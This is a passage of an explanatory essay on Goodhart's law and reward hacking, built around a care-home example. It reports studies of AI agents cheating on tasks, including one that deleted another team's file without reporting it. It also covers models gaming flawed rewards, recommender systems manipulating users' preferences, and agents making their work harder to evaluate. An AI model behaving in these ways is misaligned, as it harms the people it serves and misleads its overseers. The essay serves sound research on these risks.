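| Some free time gone | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Most free time gone | 4.2 | 0.7 | 4.9 |
| Calm at its maximum | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first the score and Ruth's life improve together, and anyone evaluating the policy at the second stage would conclude that it was working. By the third stage, her life is only as good as it was at the start. She then loses two points of free time to gain the last quarter of a point of calm.

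If she starts at (2, 2), worth 4, the same policy also takes all her free time but leaves her slightly better off, at 4.25. Optimising a crude target can therefore help someone whose life is going badly enough.

A bigger budget doesn't protect her free time. With a budget of 40, the best state is worth about 8.64, but a unit that maximises calm still cuts free time to zero and produces a life worth only 5.29. It matters more that each further point of calm or free time takes more resources than the last. If every point took the same amount, the unit could swap one for the other without changing the total. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell attribute over-optimisation to trades that are worthwhile at first but stop being so, because each further gain either matters less or uses more resources.

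### When the person ends up worse off

The theorem shows where the unmeasured features end up, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this need not make the person worse off. To guarantee harm, they add a condition that Neth calls *Compactness*: for any level of true value, the set of states that are worth at least that much and satisfy the cost limit, ignoring the floors, is closed and bounded. Roughly, a large enough change to the world in any direction either breaks the cost limit or brings true value below the chosen level. For Ruth, this means the unit can't keep taking things away from her indefinitely and make up for it with more calm.

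Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that Compactness holds if and only if optimising any incomplete proxy can push true value below any given level, provided that an unmeasured feature has a low enough floor. Neth's example satisfies Compactness. Suppose the scale for free time went below zero, to cover Ruth being held in a chair against her will. With a floor of −1, maximising calm would leave her at about (4.29, −1), worth 3.29, which is worse than either starting point. With a floor of −10, her life would be worth about −5.7, and she would be hardly any calmer than with a floor of −1.

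One of Neth's two objections to the condition is that it is too weak, because the real floors may not be low enough. Compactness holds in the original example, where free time stops at zero, yet someone who starts at (2, 2) still gains.

Compactness is also too strong, because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad a life can be. Suppose we rescale Ruth's wellbeing to run from 0 to 1, without changing which lives are better than which. Compactness no longer holds, but her best life is still at (3.32, 3.32) and maximising calm still takes away all her free time. Whether this treatment harms her surely doesn't depend on whether there is a limit to how bad her life can be.

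Neth proposes two replacements. One is *Minimal Balance*, the condition that in every state that is best for the person, at least one unmeasured feature is above its floor. For Ruth, this means the best life the unit could give her includes some of what it doesn't measure. If so, maximising the measure can't give her that life, though it might still improve on the life she has, as it does from (2, 2).

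*Actual Balance* is stronger. It requires that some unmeasured feature is above its floor now, and that every possible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the present one. For Ruth, this means she has some free time now, and no amount of calm the unit could achieve would make up for losing all of it. If this is true, full optimisation leaves her worse off than if the unit had done nothing. The condition holds at (3, 3), where her life is worth 6 and the best life without free time is worth 4.25, but it fails at (2, 2).

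A critic of Ruth's unit has to defend Actual Balance for each resident. It is plausible for someone who still enjoys the garden and argues with the radio, but less so for someone in agony, who might give up almost anything for relief. The critic doesn't need a numerical scale of wellbeing, because Actual Balance uses only judgements about which lives are better than the present one. The critic also doesn't have to settle which theory of wellbeing is right. A hedonist could accept the condition with freedom from pain as the unmeasured feature, and someone who thinks autonomy is good in itself could accept it with free time as that feature.

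Neth also suggests a way to judge whether to switch to a better objective. In the example, the best state is worth 2.40 points more than the one that maximises calm. The unit should find out what is good for Ruth, and pursue that instead, if doing so would lose less than 2.40 points.

### Do kindness and freedom compete with quiet?

These arguments assume that an unmeasured feature uses resources the unit could otherwise use to improve the measure. Without this assumption, the proof fails, because taking ten minutes from Ruth would free nothing that could be used to increase calm.

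Some kindness doesn't affect the score. A carer can talk gently to Ruth while turning her, and this takes no longer than turning her in silence. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect the talk to disappear or to survive. A manager who hired carers purely for their speed might end it by accident.

Other unmeasured goods improve the score, as when relief for Ruth's hip makes her nights quieter. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of measured and unmeasured tasks to AI. They describe unmeasured qualities that "free-ride" on work directed at measured ones. They argue that this reduces the neglect of unmeasured qualities but doesn't remove it, because some will be only loosely connected to anything in the score.

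Freedom is the most at risk, because exercising it can directly lower the score, as Ruth's walks to the kitchen do. A larger budget wouldn't protect it, since even with unlimited staff time the unit could raise its score by keeping her in her room.

The proof treats each unmeasured feature separately, so it doesn't require all of them to trade off against the measure. A unit that maximised quiet might keep Ruth's painkillers and the carer's gentle voice but still stop her going for toast.

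The theorem also assumes that the optimiser is interested only in the proxy, which is true of few carers. Wang and Huang's model allows for mixed motives. A number λ between 0 and 1 represents how far the score drives behaviour, and concern for the real goal drives the rest. Unmeasured qualities then get too little effort, but not necessarily none.

Suppose quiet and comfort matter equally, and the result of each kind of work grows with the square root of the time a carer spends on it. An equal split of her time is then best. If only quiet counts towards the score, with a weight equal to its true importance, and λ is 0.5, she spends 80 per cent of her time on quiet and 20 per cent on comfort. If λ is 0.9, she spends 1 per cent on comfort. Conscience therefore helps a lot in this model, but a strong enough incentive can almost cancel its effect.

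Wang and Huang also argue that evaluation falls behind as a program gets more tools, because the tools interact. If evaluators have to check each tool and each pair of tools, a program that can use the medication chart, the lights, the locks and the log needs 10 checks. A program with ten tools needs 55. Unless the evaluation budget grows as fast as the square of the number of tools, the share of checks that evaluators can complete falls towards zero. However, this count ignores that some checks matter much more than others. Access to both the medication chart and the log is more worrying than access to both the lights and the log.

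### Measuring everything with the wrong weights

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that measuring free time too may not be enough. They study proxies that rise with every feature the person cares about but trade the features off at the wrong rate. Fully optimising such a proxy leads to the frontier, the set of states where nobody can increase one feature without reducing another. But every point on the frontier, including those worst for the person, is the best one according to some proxy of this kind.

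In Neth's example, suppose the unit scores both calm and free time but gives calm four times the weight of free time. The highest-scoring state is then (4, 2), worth 6, so a resident who started at (3, 3) gains nothing. If calm has 19 times the weight, the highest-scoring state is (4.25, 0), the same as if the unit didn't measure free time.

Cross and colleagues show that harmful weightings exist, but do not show that designers are likely to choose them. A unit that got the weights slightly wrong would still do well here, since giving calm twice the weight leads to a life worth about 6.47, close to the best possible. The result matters most where people disagree about the weights, as a funder worried about falls and a resident who wants to walk about very likely will.

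### Why safe proxies are rare

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy is safe to optimise by any method at all. They call a proxy and a true objective *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

J₁ and J₂ are the average total rewards a policy earns under the true objective and the proxy, respectively. The proxy is *unhackable* if switching from one policy to another never raises J₂ while lowering J₁.

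Some simple proxies pass this test. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable, because leaving out the kitchen never reverses a ranking. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, the proxy ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which is the reverse of the owner's ranking. In this example, a designer can safely leave things out as long as together they matter no more than any single thing left in, but a unit that measures only quiet leaves out a great deal.

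The robot has only eight policies, one for each combination of rooms. Skalse and colleagues prove that when an optimiser can instead choose from all possible policies, including those that leave some choices to chance, a proxy is unhackable only if it is trivial (it gives every policy the same score) or equivalent to the true objective (it ranks all policies in the same order).

A lottery shows why. Suppose the best possible care scores 1 on both the log and Ruth's wellbeing, and the worst scores 0 on both. Sedation scores 0.9 on the log but only 0.3 on wellbeing. A policy that gives Ruth the best care with a probability of 60 per cent, and the worst care otherwise, averages 0.6 on both. Sedation therefore scores higher than the lottery on the log but lower on wellbeing. Whenever a policy's two scores differ, some lottery has an average between them, so the two measures rank the policy and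 that lottery in opposite orders. This simple version of the proof applies to policies that can stick with whichever plan the lottery picked. Skalse and colleagues extend the result to policies that respond only to the current situation, and show that it still holds among policies that come close to the highest possible score.

Limiting the options to a finite list of policies helps, because some unhackable proxy then always exists that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true objective. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result slightly by requiring that the policies differ from one another in more than one respect. If Ruth's unit could only do nothing or look for the cause of her distress, even the count of quiet nights would rank the two correctly.

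*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also shows that a program planning with an accurate measure of Ruth's wellbeing could still prefer the worse policy if it was wrong about how she responds to a drug. Restricting the program to a finite list of policies does not always prevent this, but planning over a short enough period keeps the error within a chosen limit.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it treats a tiny disagreement in ranking like a disastrous one. A proxy can also be hackable without any optimiser ever hacking it. The theorem covers even policies that nobody would propose, such as assigning Ruth's care by lottery. It still rules out a general guarantee, so anyone who claims that a particular count is safe to maximise has to say which actions the optimiser can take.

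### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

These theorems don't explain why a measure that used to track wellbeing stops doing so. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which this can happen.

| Kind | What happens | In a care home |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest scores also selects for luck and error | The unit with the most quiet nights wins a prize, then has an ordinary month |
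| Extremal | Extreme scores come from conditions where the old relationship breaks down | Fewer calls usually mean better sleep, but total silence may mean that Ruth is unconscious |
| Causal | An action changes the measure without changing the goal in the same way | A sedative stops the calling but leaves the painful hip |
| Adversarial | Someone with other aims exploits the measure | A manager turns away applicants who are likely to shout |

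Regressional effects are unavoidable with an imperfect measure, but they are the mildest. In the simplest model, people with higher scores still do better on average, but by less than their scores suggest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls them the easiest kind to beat, because a statistician can correct for them by expecting less of extreme scores. Extremal effects are harder to anticipate because the data come from ordinary nights and the effects appear on nights unlike any of those.

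Manheim and Garrabrant warn that these kinds of effect often occur together. The American nursing homes that added false schizophrenia diagnoses show a causal effect, because the diagnoses lowered the official rate without changing anyone's tablets. They also show an adversarial effect, because the regulator set the measure and the homes had their own reasons to improve their results on it.

### Speed, error and people who respond

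Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem describes where optimisation ends but, as Neth points out, not how long it takes to get there. Ruth is 84, so if her unit needed thirty years to reach the bottom row of the table, she might spend the rest of her life in the rows where things were improving. A program that could try new combinations every night might reach the bottom row in a month.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how capable an optimiser has to be before it does serious harm. They give conditions under which a very capable agent that pursues a fixed proxy does worse than one that acts at random. An untrained robot that moves at random, for example, will probably just fall over, which is useless but fairly harmless. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's abilities by the right amount gives good results, much as stopping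 early does in Ruth's table. But the proof concerns situations in which most outcomes are far worse than the present and a designer can't supply enough information to rule them out. It may therefore suit a superintelligent agent better than a care unit, where a system can do harm, such as sedating someone, without extraordinary skill.

A proxy can also do harm by slowing improvement. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) studies programs that learn by gradually making high-scoring actions more likely. Suppose such a program starts out choosing a bad action more often than the best one. If the bad action scores below the best one but above the program's current average, learning can stall near the bad action. In the earlier example of a monthly score, with enough penalties, finding the cause of Ruth's distress scored 23 points and sedating her scored 22.8. A program that already sedated most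 residents might keep doing so for a long time, even though good care now scored higher.

The basic model also omits measurement error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measure as the goal plus an error, M = G + ξ, and examines what happens to the goal when M is very high. If errors follow a bell curve, huge ones are so rare that pushing for a higher M does little damage. If huge errors are common enough compared with huge successes, the highest scores come mostly from error, and among them a higher score can go with a worse result.

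That analysis assumes that the error is unrelated to how well the person is doing. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops this assumption. If the errors follow a bell curve and vary less than the goal does, the goal keeps rising as M rises, even though M becomes less and less informative about differences among the top scores. The paper also constructs a case where M overstates the goal most when the goal is lowest, and the goal then falls towards its minimum as M rises. It falls faster when huge errors are rarer, so knowing how common they are isn't enough to predict what happens to the goal.

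The second case looks more like Ruth's unit. A night log is probably fairly accurate for a contented resident and most misleading for one who is sedated and in pain. But the second case is a constructed example, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for research on which kinds of error occur in practice.

Finally, most of these models contain one optimiser and a world that doesn't respond to it. In a real unit, Ruth's daughter may complain, an inspector may arrive unannounced or a carer may ignore the target, and any of them could stop the decline before free time reached zero. People can also make matters worse. Wang and Huang conjecture that, above some level of ability, an AI agent gains more by making its work harder to evaluate than by doing it better, so a more capable agent could leave the people it serves worse off. They have only a partial argument for this, but the nursing homes that sent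 regulators false "corrections" had already found that misleading an evaluator is sometimes easier than meeting its requirements.

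## Experiments with software trained on health and traffic measures

A real care home can't easily check how far its score has drifted from its residents' wellbeing, because nobody records their wellbeing. In a simulator, researchers can write one formula for the proxy score and another for wellbeing. They train a program on the proxy alone, then calculate how well it did on both.

Most of these experiments use *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and receives a reward for the results. Over many attempts, it shifts towards the actions that earn the most total reward. The *true reward* is the researchers' formula for the true objective, and a program trained on a proxy never receives it.

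### Nine flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) carried out the first systematic study of this kind in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They used four simulators, covering motorway traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin treatment for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxies and trained programs of different sizes on them. The largest programs had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many adjustable parameters as the smallest.

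| Simulator | Flaw in the proxy | True reward as programs grew |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No harm |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Fell suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Fell suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed counted only near the junction | Fell suddenly |
| COVID-19 | Too little weight on health | No harm |
| COVID-19 | Political cost left out | Fell suddenly |
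| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No harm |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | No harm |
| Blood glucose | Health risk replaces cost | Fell, but not suddenly |

With five of the nine proxies, larger programs earned less of the true reward. With four of them, the reward dropped abruptly once the program passed a certain size, and the results from smaller programs gave little warning. A care company that tried a small program in one home, liked the results and then bought a larger version might get no warning either.

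Pan and colleagues also made programs more capable in other ways. When the cars could adjust their acceleration more finely, the proxy reward stayed about the same but the true reward fell. When the pandemic program received more test results, its true reward tended to fall slightly. Better sensors in Ruth's room might therefore do nothing for her if the unit kept using the same score.

### The car that wouldn't merge

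In one traffic simulation, a program controls a few cars joining a motorway, where the other cars behave like human drivers. The designers want short commutes, but they train the program to maximise a proxy, average speed. Small programs learned to join the traffic, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger programs kept their cars stopped on the slip road, which avoided this slowdown.

An example with invented figures shows why keeping a car waiting earns more reward. Suppose 19 cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If it joins and everyone slows to 50 miles an hour, the average speed is 50. If it stays put, the others can do 60, and the average is 57. The waiting car's speed stays at zero, so a longer wait doesn't lower the average any further, though it does lengthen the passenger's commute.

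Averages across a care unit have the same weakness. In a unit with 20 residents, one resident with an incident every day lowers the unit's share of incident-free days by only five percentage points. Because she already has an incident every day, neglecting her further doesn't affect the score, and staff can spend the time they save on residents whose scores can still improve.

### Restrictions before anyone looked ill

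The pandemic program received test results each day and could tighten, loosen or keep the city's restrictions, which had five levels. Its proxy counted public health and the economy but left out political cost. Larger programs tightened the restrictions much earlier than smaller ones, while intensive-care wards still had few COVID-19 patients. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restriction low.

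Many people would call that good policy. It scores badly only because the true reward includes a penalty for restricting people who can't yet see a reason for it. Pan and colleagues justify this penalty by the risk of public unrest rather than by the value of freedom to the people who lose it.

People could disagree in the same way about whether to keep Ruth in her room when she has never fallen. A simulator couldn't settle this, because someone would first have to decide how much weight to give each outcome.

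### The proxies that did no harm

Four proxies caused no harm as programs grew, so a flawed measure doesn't always lead to bad results. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded the program for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the ordinary game score. Larger programs flew better, survived longer and collected points for passing checkpoints, so both rewards rose. Good flying raised the proxy reward much as turning Ruth at midnight improves the log.

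Some programs, however, found a bug that let the plane survive by staying still at the start of the level. The finding of "no harm" also applies only to larger programs. When Pan and colleagues trained a program for longer on the proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement, the true reward rose at first and then fell, as in the theoretical example of Ruth's calm and free time.

An audit that only checks whether the proxy and the true reward are correlated could miss the harm. In most of the simulations, the two were still positively correlated after training, even when the true reward had dropped. This can happen because the correlation is measured across runs of the same policy. In a unit that sedates everyone, for example, residents with fewer incidents may still be slightly better off than the others, even though all of them are worse off than before.

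Pan and colleagues also tested ways of detecting a harmful policy without access to the true reward. They compared each policy's choices with those of a smaller program that people had already judged acceptable. Each detector's score was its chance of ranking a harmful policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, which would be 50 per cent by guessing. Every detector they reported scored below 60 per cent on at least one task. For the pandemic policies, one detector scored 88 per cent and another 45 per cent, so an inspector would have to know in advance which to trust.

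### Measuring harm against ordinary practice

The study shows that proxies can fail, but it doesn't define a reasonable proxy. The general theorems don't help much, because they count almost any imperfect proxy as hackable. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from how people choose a measure. A designer has some ordinary behaviour in mind and picks a number that correlates with good results under that behaviour. Average speed is a sensible choice for a designer thinking of normal drivers, because they don't stop on slip roads indefinitely.

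They call the ordinary behaviour the *base policy*. A reward P is a proxy for the true reward R if the two have a positive correlation, r, across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy:

r = E₀[ (P − mean of P)/σ_P × (R − mean of R)/σ_R ] > 0

E₀ is the average under the base policy, and the standard deviations σ_P and σ_R measure how much the two rewards vary under that policy. This definition requires much less of a proxy than medicine requires of a surrogate endpoint. Under it, Ruth's quiet nights are a proxy for her comfort if the two usually went together before anyone rewarded the unit for quiet.

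*Reward hacking* then means optimising the proxy and ending up with less true reward than the base policy earns. If π is the new policy, π₀ the base policy and J_R the average true reward, the condition is:

J_R(π) < J_R(π₀)

A program that brings only a small improvement isn't hacking by this definition, even if it could have done much better. The definition also excludes measures that nobody would reasonably have chosen. If a unit scored itself on how often Ruth cried in pain, and tried to increase the number, she would be worse off because the measure was terrible, not because the unit had hacked a plausible one.

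Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in settings including versions of the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators. As base policies, they used programs trained to imitate a standard model of human driving, a mixture of real and invented government strategies, and an existing type of automatic insulin controller. In all three simulators, the proxy was correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimising the proxy without restriction led to much worse results than the base policy.

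They then penalised programs for departing from the base policy in the actions they took or the states they reached. A state is the situation the program faces, such as the patient's blood glucose. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. All figures are negative, and those closer to zero are better.

| Policy | Glucose (thousands) | Pandemic | Traffic (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
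| Base policy | −72.6 | −12.26 | −2.28 |
| Proxy optimised freely | −599.0 | −29.57 | −57.38 |
| Best result with limits on actions | −73.4 | −12.20 | −1.29 |
| Best result with limits on states | −47.6 | −10.24 | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 | −2.65 | −0.93 |

The freely optimised glucose program did about eight times as badly as the ordinary controller on a standard measure of health risk. A program trained on the same flawed proxy, but with a limit on the states it could bring about, beat the ordinary controller and closed about 86 per cent of the gap between that controller and a program trained on the true reward. In the pandemic simulator, the best limit closed only about 21 per cent of the corresponding gap.

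These results come from favourable conditions, and they can't show how common reward hacking is. Laidlaw and colleagues chose simulators already known for it and adjusted the training settings to make sure it would occur. They also tried several strengths for each limit, and the table shows the one with the best true reward. A real designer couldn't choose that way, because they can't measure the true reward. The strength mattered a lot. For the type of limit that gave the best glucose result, only three of the seven strengths beat the base policy, and both the weakest and the strongest did worse than it.

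### Small doses that add up

The limits on actions failed almost completely in the glucose simulator, for a reason that applies to any long course of treatment. The proxy gave heavy weight to the cost of insulin, so the program learned to give slightly less insulin than the ordinary controller. Each dose looked normal, but together the low doses let the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range, which would seldom have happened under the ordinary controller. A limit on the patient's glucose levels catches drift that a limit on single doses can miss.

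The same could happen with a sedative. Suppose software suggests slightly larger doses for Ruth than her doctor would usually give. A pharmacist who compares each prescription with ordinary practice might approve them all. After two months, Ruth is asleep at noon and no longer recognises the programme on the radio. Someone who compared her current routine with her old one would notice the change.

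Laidlaw and colleagues prove a bound that supports limiting states. Let χ² (chi-squared) measure how much the new policy changes the mix of situations and actions. For each combination of the two, take the change in its share, square it and divide by its share under the base policy, then add up the results. Write J_P for the average proxy reward. The bound is:

(J_R(π) − J_R(π₀))/σ_R ≥ (1/r) × [ (J_P(π) − J_P(π₀))/σ_P − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ]

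The left side is the improvement in the true reward. The right side starts with the improvement in the proxy and subtracts a penalty for departing from ordinary practice. If the right side is above zero, the new policy must be better than the base policy. The penalty is smaller when the proxy and the true reward are more closely correlated, and it grows quickly when a policy makes rare situations common. The paper also proves that penalising changes in actions alone does not, in general, give a comparable guarantee.

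Suppose the correlation in Ruth's unit is 0.6, staff normally sedate her on 2 per cent of nights, and a new policy sedates her every night. If sedation is the only thing that changes, χ² is 49, so the penalty is 0.8 × 7, or 5.6 standard deviations. Raising her incident-free days from 20 to 29 a month improves the log by only about 0.64 standard deviations. The right side is therefore far below zero, and the bound doesn't establish whether she is better or worse off. A policy that sedated her on 4 per cent of nights would have a penalty of only about 0.11 standard deviations.

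Nobody can calculate χ² exactly in a complicated simulator, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second program to tell whether a state came from the new policy or the base policy. The first program lost reward for reaching states that were much more common under its own policy than under the base policy. For a chatbot that gives a single reply to a single prompt, limiting actions is equivalent to limiting states, which may be why developers have managed with limits on actions. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two to differ for programs that hold long conversations or use tools, such as a companion program that talked to Ruth every day for a year.

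### When ordinary practice is the problem

The method protects people from a program that departs from ordinary practice, so it offers little protection where ordinary practice is bad. Suppose a different unit already sedates Ruth on 98 per cent of nights, and a new program would never sedate her. χ² is again 49, and with the same correlation the penalty is still 5.6 standard deviations. A limit strict enough to have prevented her sedation in a good unit would make it just as hard to end her sedation in this one.

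The bound provides no guarantee at all for a good idea that nobody has tried, because it applies only to policies that stay within situations and actions that sometimes occur under the base policy. If no carer has ever sat with Ruth at night, the bound doesn't cover a policy of sitting with her.

The definition of hacking has a related weakness, because it compares the result only with what happened before. If a home routinely ties residents to their chairs, and a program finds a slightly more comfortable way to tie them, the program has improved on the base policy, so by this definition it hasn't hacked anything. Few people would say that it was serving the residents well.

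This may also help explain the modest improvement in the pandemic simulator. The base policy came partly from strategies that governments had used, and a program trained on the true reward did far better than any program that had to stay near them. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the base policy is already close to the best possible, a new policy that satisfies the bound will be too. A care company would therefore need evidence that its existing care was good before using the method, and much of the argument about measures arises because that evidence is missing.

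### The same patient with opposite rewards

The two studies' glucose results need careful comparison because their proxies are nearly opposite. Pan and colleagues trained programs on a proxy that counted health risk but not the cost of treatment. Their true reward was the total expected cost, including insulin and emergency visits, for a patient who can't easily afford either. Laidlaw and colleagues treated health risk as the true reward, and their proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin.

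In the first study, larger programs reduced the patient's risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit would pay for about 4,200 units. At those prices, the larger programs' treatment still cost the patient more overall. The researchers counted this as a fall in the true reward, though a patient who could afford the insulin might count it as a success.

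A simulator's "true" reward is therefore somebody's decision about what matters. Both studies still show that a program can raise its score on one formula while lowering its score on another, but neither shows what a diabetic patient would want. A unit that borrowed either formula would be making a choice on the patient's behalf.

### Rewards in intensive care

In 2018, Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues faced a similar choice when they trained a program on hospital records to recommend doses of intravenous fluid and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They rewarded the program when a patient was alive after 90 days and penalised it when the patient had died. Survival matters in itself and is hard to fake. But it is measured long after the doses are given, so it is hard to tell which of them helped. It also leaves out survivors' quality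 of life, which might matter as much as survival for someone of Ruth's age.

Aniruddh Raghu and colleagues had earlier added rewards based on readings taken during treatment, including blood lactate and a standard organ-failure score. These readings give the program feedback every few hours, but they are surrogate measures. The organ-failure score rises when a patient is given drugs to support blood pressure, so a program rewarded for lowering the score could gain by withholding those drugs, even from a patient who needed them.

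Both programs learned from records of what doctors had done, without treating any patients. This protects patients during training but makes the results harder to check. Sicker patients usually get more drugs, so unless the records contain everything the doctors took into account, a program can treat the extra drugs as a cause of death when they are a sign of severe illness. In the glucose simulator, researchers could run the new policy and see what happened to the simulated patient.

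### How often language models cheat

Unlike these controllers, language models can often tell what a task is for, but they sometimes cheat anyway. The AI safety company Gray Swan gives agents ordinary tasks with an opportunity to take an improper shortcut. As of December 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which each cheated, averaged across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 per cent, and its GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 1.1 per cent. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent.

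The range is much wider across all the models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 per cent of runs and Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. In one scenario, a user asked an agent to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. The user got more space, much as Ruth's unit gets a quiet corridor by moving her out.

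Even the low rates could matter in daily use. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that the rate should be very close to zero, because agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day. Suppose a program looked after 40 residents and had one chance a day to cheat with each of them. At a rate of 0.8 per cent, it would cheat about ten times a month. At 4.1 per cent, the rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, it would cheat about 49 times.

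The rate also depends heavily on the test. Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 11 per cent on CheatBench, a benchmark from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. That was the lowest rate on the list, but nearly three times the model's rate in Gray Swan's test. Gray Swan's figures are uncertain too, and Faisal reports a range of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for this model.

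*Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 models on tasks that required a series of steps with software tools, and found that they cheated at rates from 0 to 13.9 per cent. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. A care program might therefore behave well with residents who are easy to help but take shortcuts with someone whose distress nobody can explain.

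A care company can't use these rates to judge whether its measure is sound, because the tests measure how often an agent takes a shortcut that the task's author would reject. The glucose program gave less insulin because the formula rewarded it for saving money, and it did so without tampering with its reward or hiding its doses. A language model that never took such shortcuts could do similar harm by following a bad instruction.

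Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned a set of classic reinforcement learning tests into text so that language models could take them as agents. The models gamed the flawed rewards even when researchers stated them openly, and standard fixes didn't correct this. In one of the original tests, a robot that waters tomatoes can earn a high proxy reward by standing where every tomato appears to be watered.

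A low rate of cheating gives some protection, because a model that rarely falsifies records is less likely to leave Ruth's shouting out of the log. But if the unit asks for as few incidents as possible within the law, and a doctor is willing to prescribe the sedative, the model can recommend the sedative openly, record every dose accurately and still pass a test for cheating.

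## Systems that change what the person wants or reports

Suppose a care company stops counting incidents and asks the residents instead. Every evening, Ruth rates her satisfaction from 1 to 10 on a tablet by her bed, and the unit tries to raise her average. This score has advantages over the night log. Ruth can give a low rating if a sedative leaves her groggy and bored, and she will probably give a higher one if a carer finds out about her hip than if the carer closes the door.

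But the unit can also raise the rating by changing what Ruth wants or reports. Suppose her satisfaction depends on the gap between what she hopes for and what she gets. She would like to sit in the garden five days a week, and staff take her twice. The unit can take her on three more days, or it can get her used to hoping for two. It could also change only what she reports, perhaps by letting her know that low ratings upset the night carer.

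A system has an *influence incentive* when its objective gives it a reason to change what a person wants, believes or reports. The satisfaction score creates one because the unit partly controls what the score measures.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Most methods for training AI systems assume that a person's preferences stay fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption. In their model, a person has a state of mind, θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change it. If the person rates each action in the state of mind they are in at the time, the system's total score is:

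R(a₁ | θ₁) + R(a₂ | θ₂) + R(a₃ | θ₃) + …

Here aₜ is the system's action at step t, and R(aₜ | θₜ) is the rating a person in state of mind θₜ gives that action.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. The theories turn him into a conspiracy theorist, and he stays one until the system stops showing them, then goes back to normal.

| What the system does | Rating from ordinary Bob | Rating from Bob the conspiracy theorist |
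|---|---|---|
| Shows him conspiracy theories | −100 | +100 |
| Leaves him alone | +10 | −100 |

Showing Bob the theories loses the system 100 points at the first step, because ordinary Bob hates them, and gains it 100 at every later step. Over two steps, the system scores 0 by influencing him and 20 by leaving him alone. Over three steps, the scores are 100 and 30, and each further step widens the gap by 90.

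Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for people with two possible states of mind, where the change from one to the other is permanent. If the best average rating after the change is higher than the best average without it by any fixed margin, a system that plans far enough ahead will make the change. Ruth might be miserable for a fortnight while she learns to stop asking for the garden, but two years of contented ratings would easily outweigh that fortnight's low ones.

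Bob's later ratings are sincere, so someone who cares only about satisfaction could accept the result. But they would have to add up ratings that Bob gave in two different states of mind, which assumes that 100 points means the same in both. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone can establish that it does.

### Whose preferences should count?

The system could instead judge every step by Bob's initial preferences or by his final ones. This choice completely changes the three-step totals.

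| Preferences used to judge all three steps | Leave Bob alone | Show him the theories |
|---|---|---|
| Those he has at each moment | 30 | 100 |
| Those he had at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Those he has at the end | 30 | 300 |

Judging the system by Bob's final preferences is the most dangerous choice for him, because his original objections no longer count. Judging it by his initial preferences protects him, but only because he didn't want the theories at the start. If he was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would score highest by keeping him one, and it would try to win him back if he lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*. For example, if Ruth arrived at the unit a week after a bereavement and wanted to see nobody, a program that fixed her preferences that week would still be turning visitors away months later, even if she wanted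 company by then.

A system that follows someone's initial preferences can even make them permanently unhappy. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has always wanted to be a poet, whether or not it makes him happy. His AI assistant can motivate him to become one, but once he is a poet he hates it. A system that judges by his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, while one that judges by his preferences at each moment leaves him alone. Neither rule protects both men, because only the rule based on initial preferences protects Bob.

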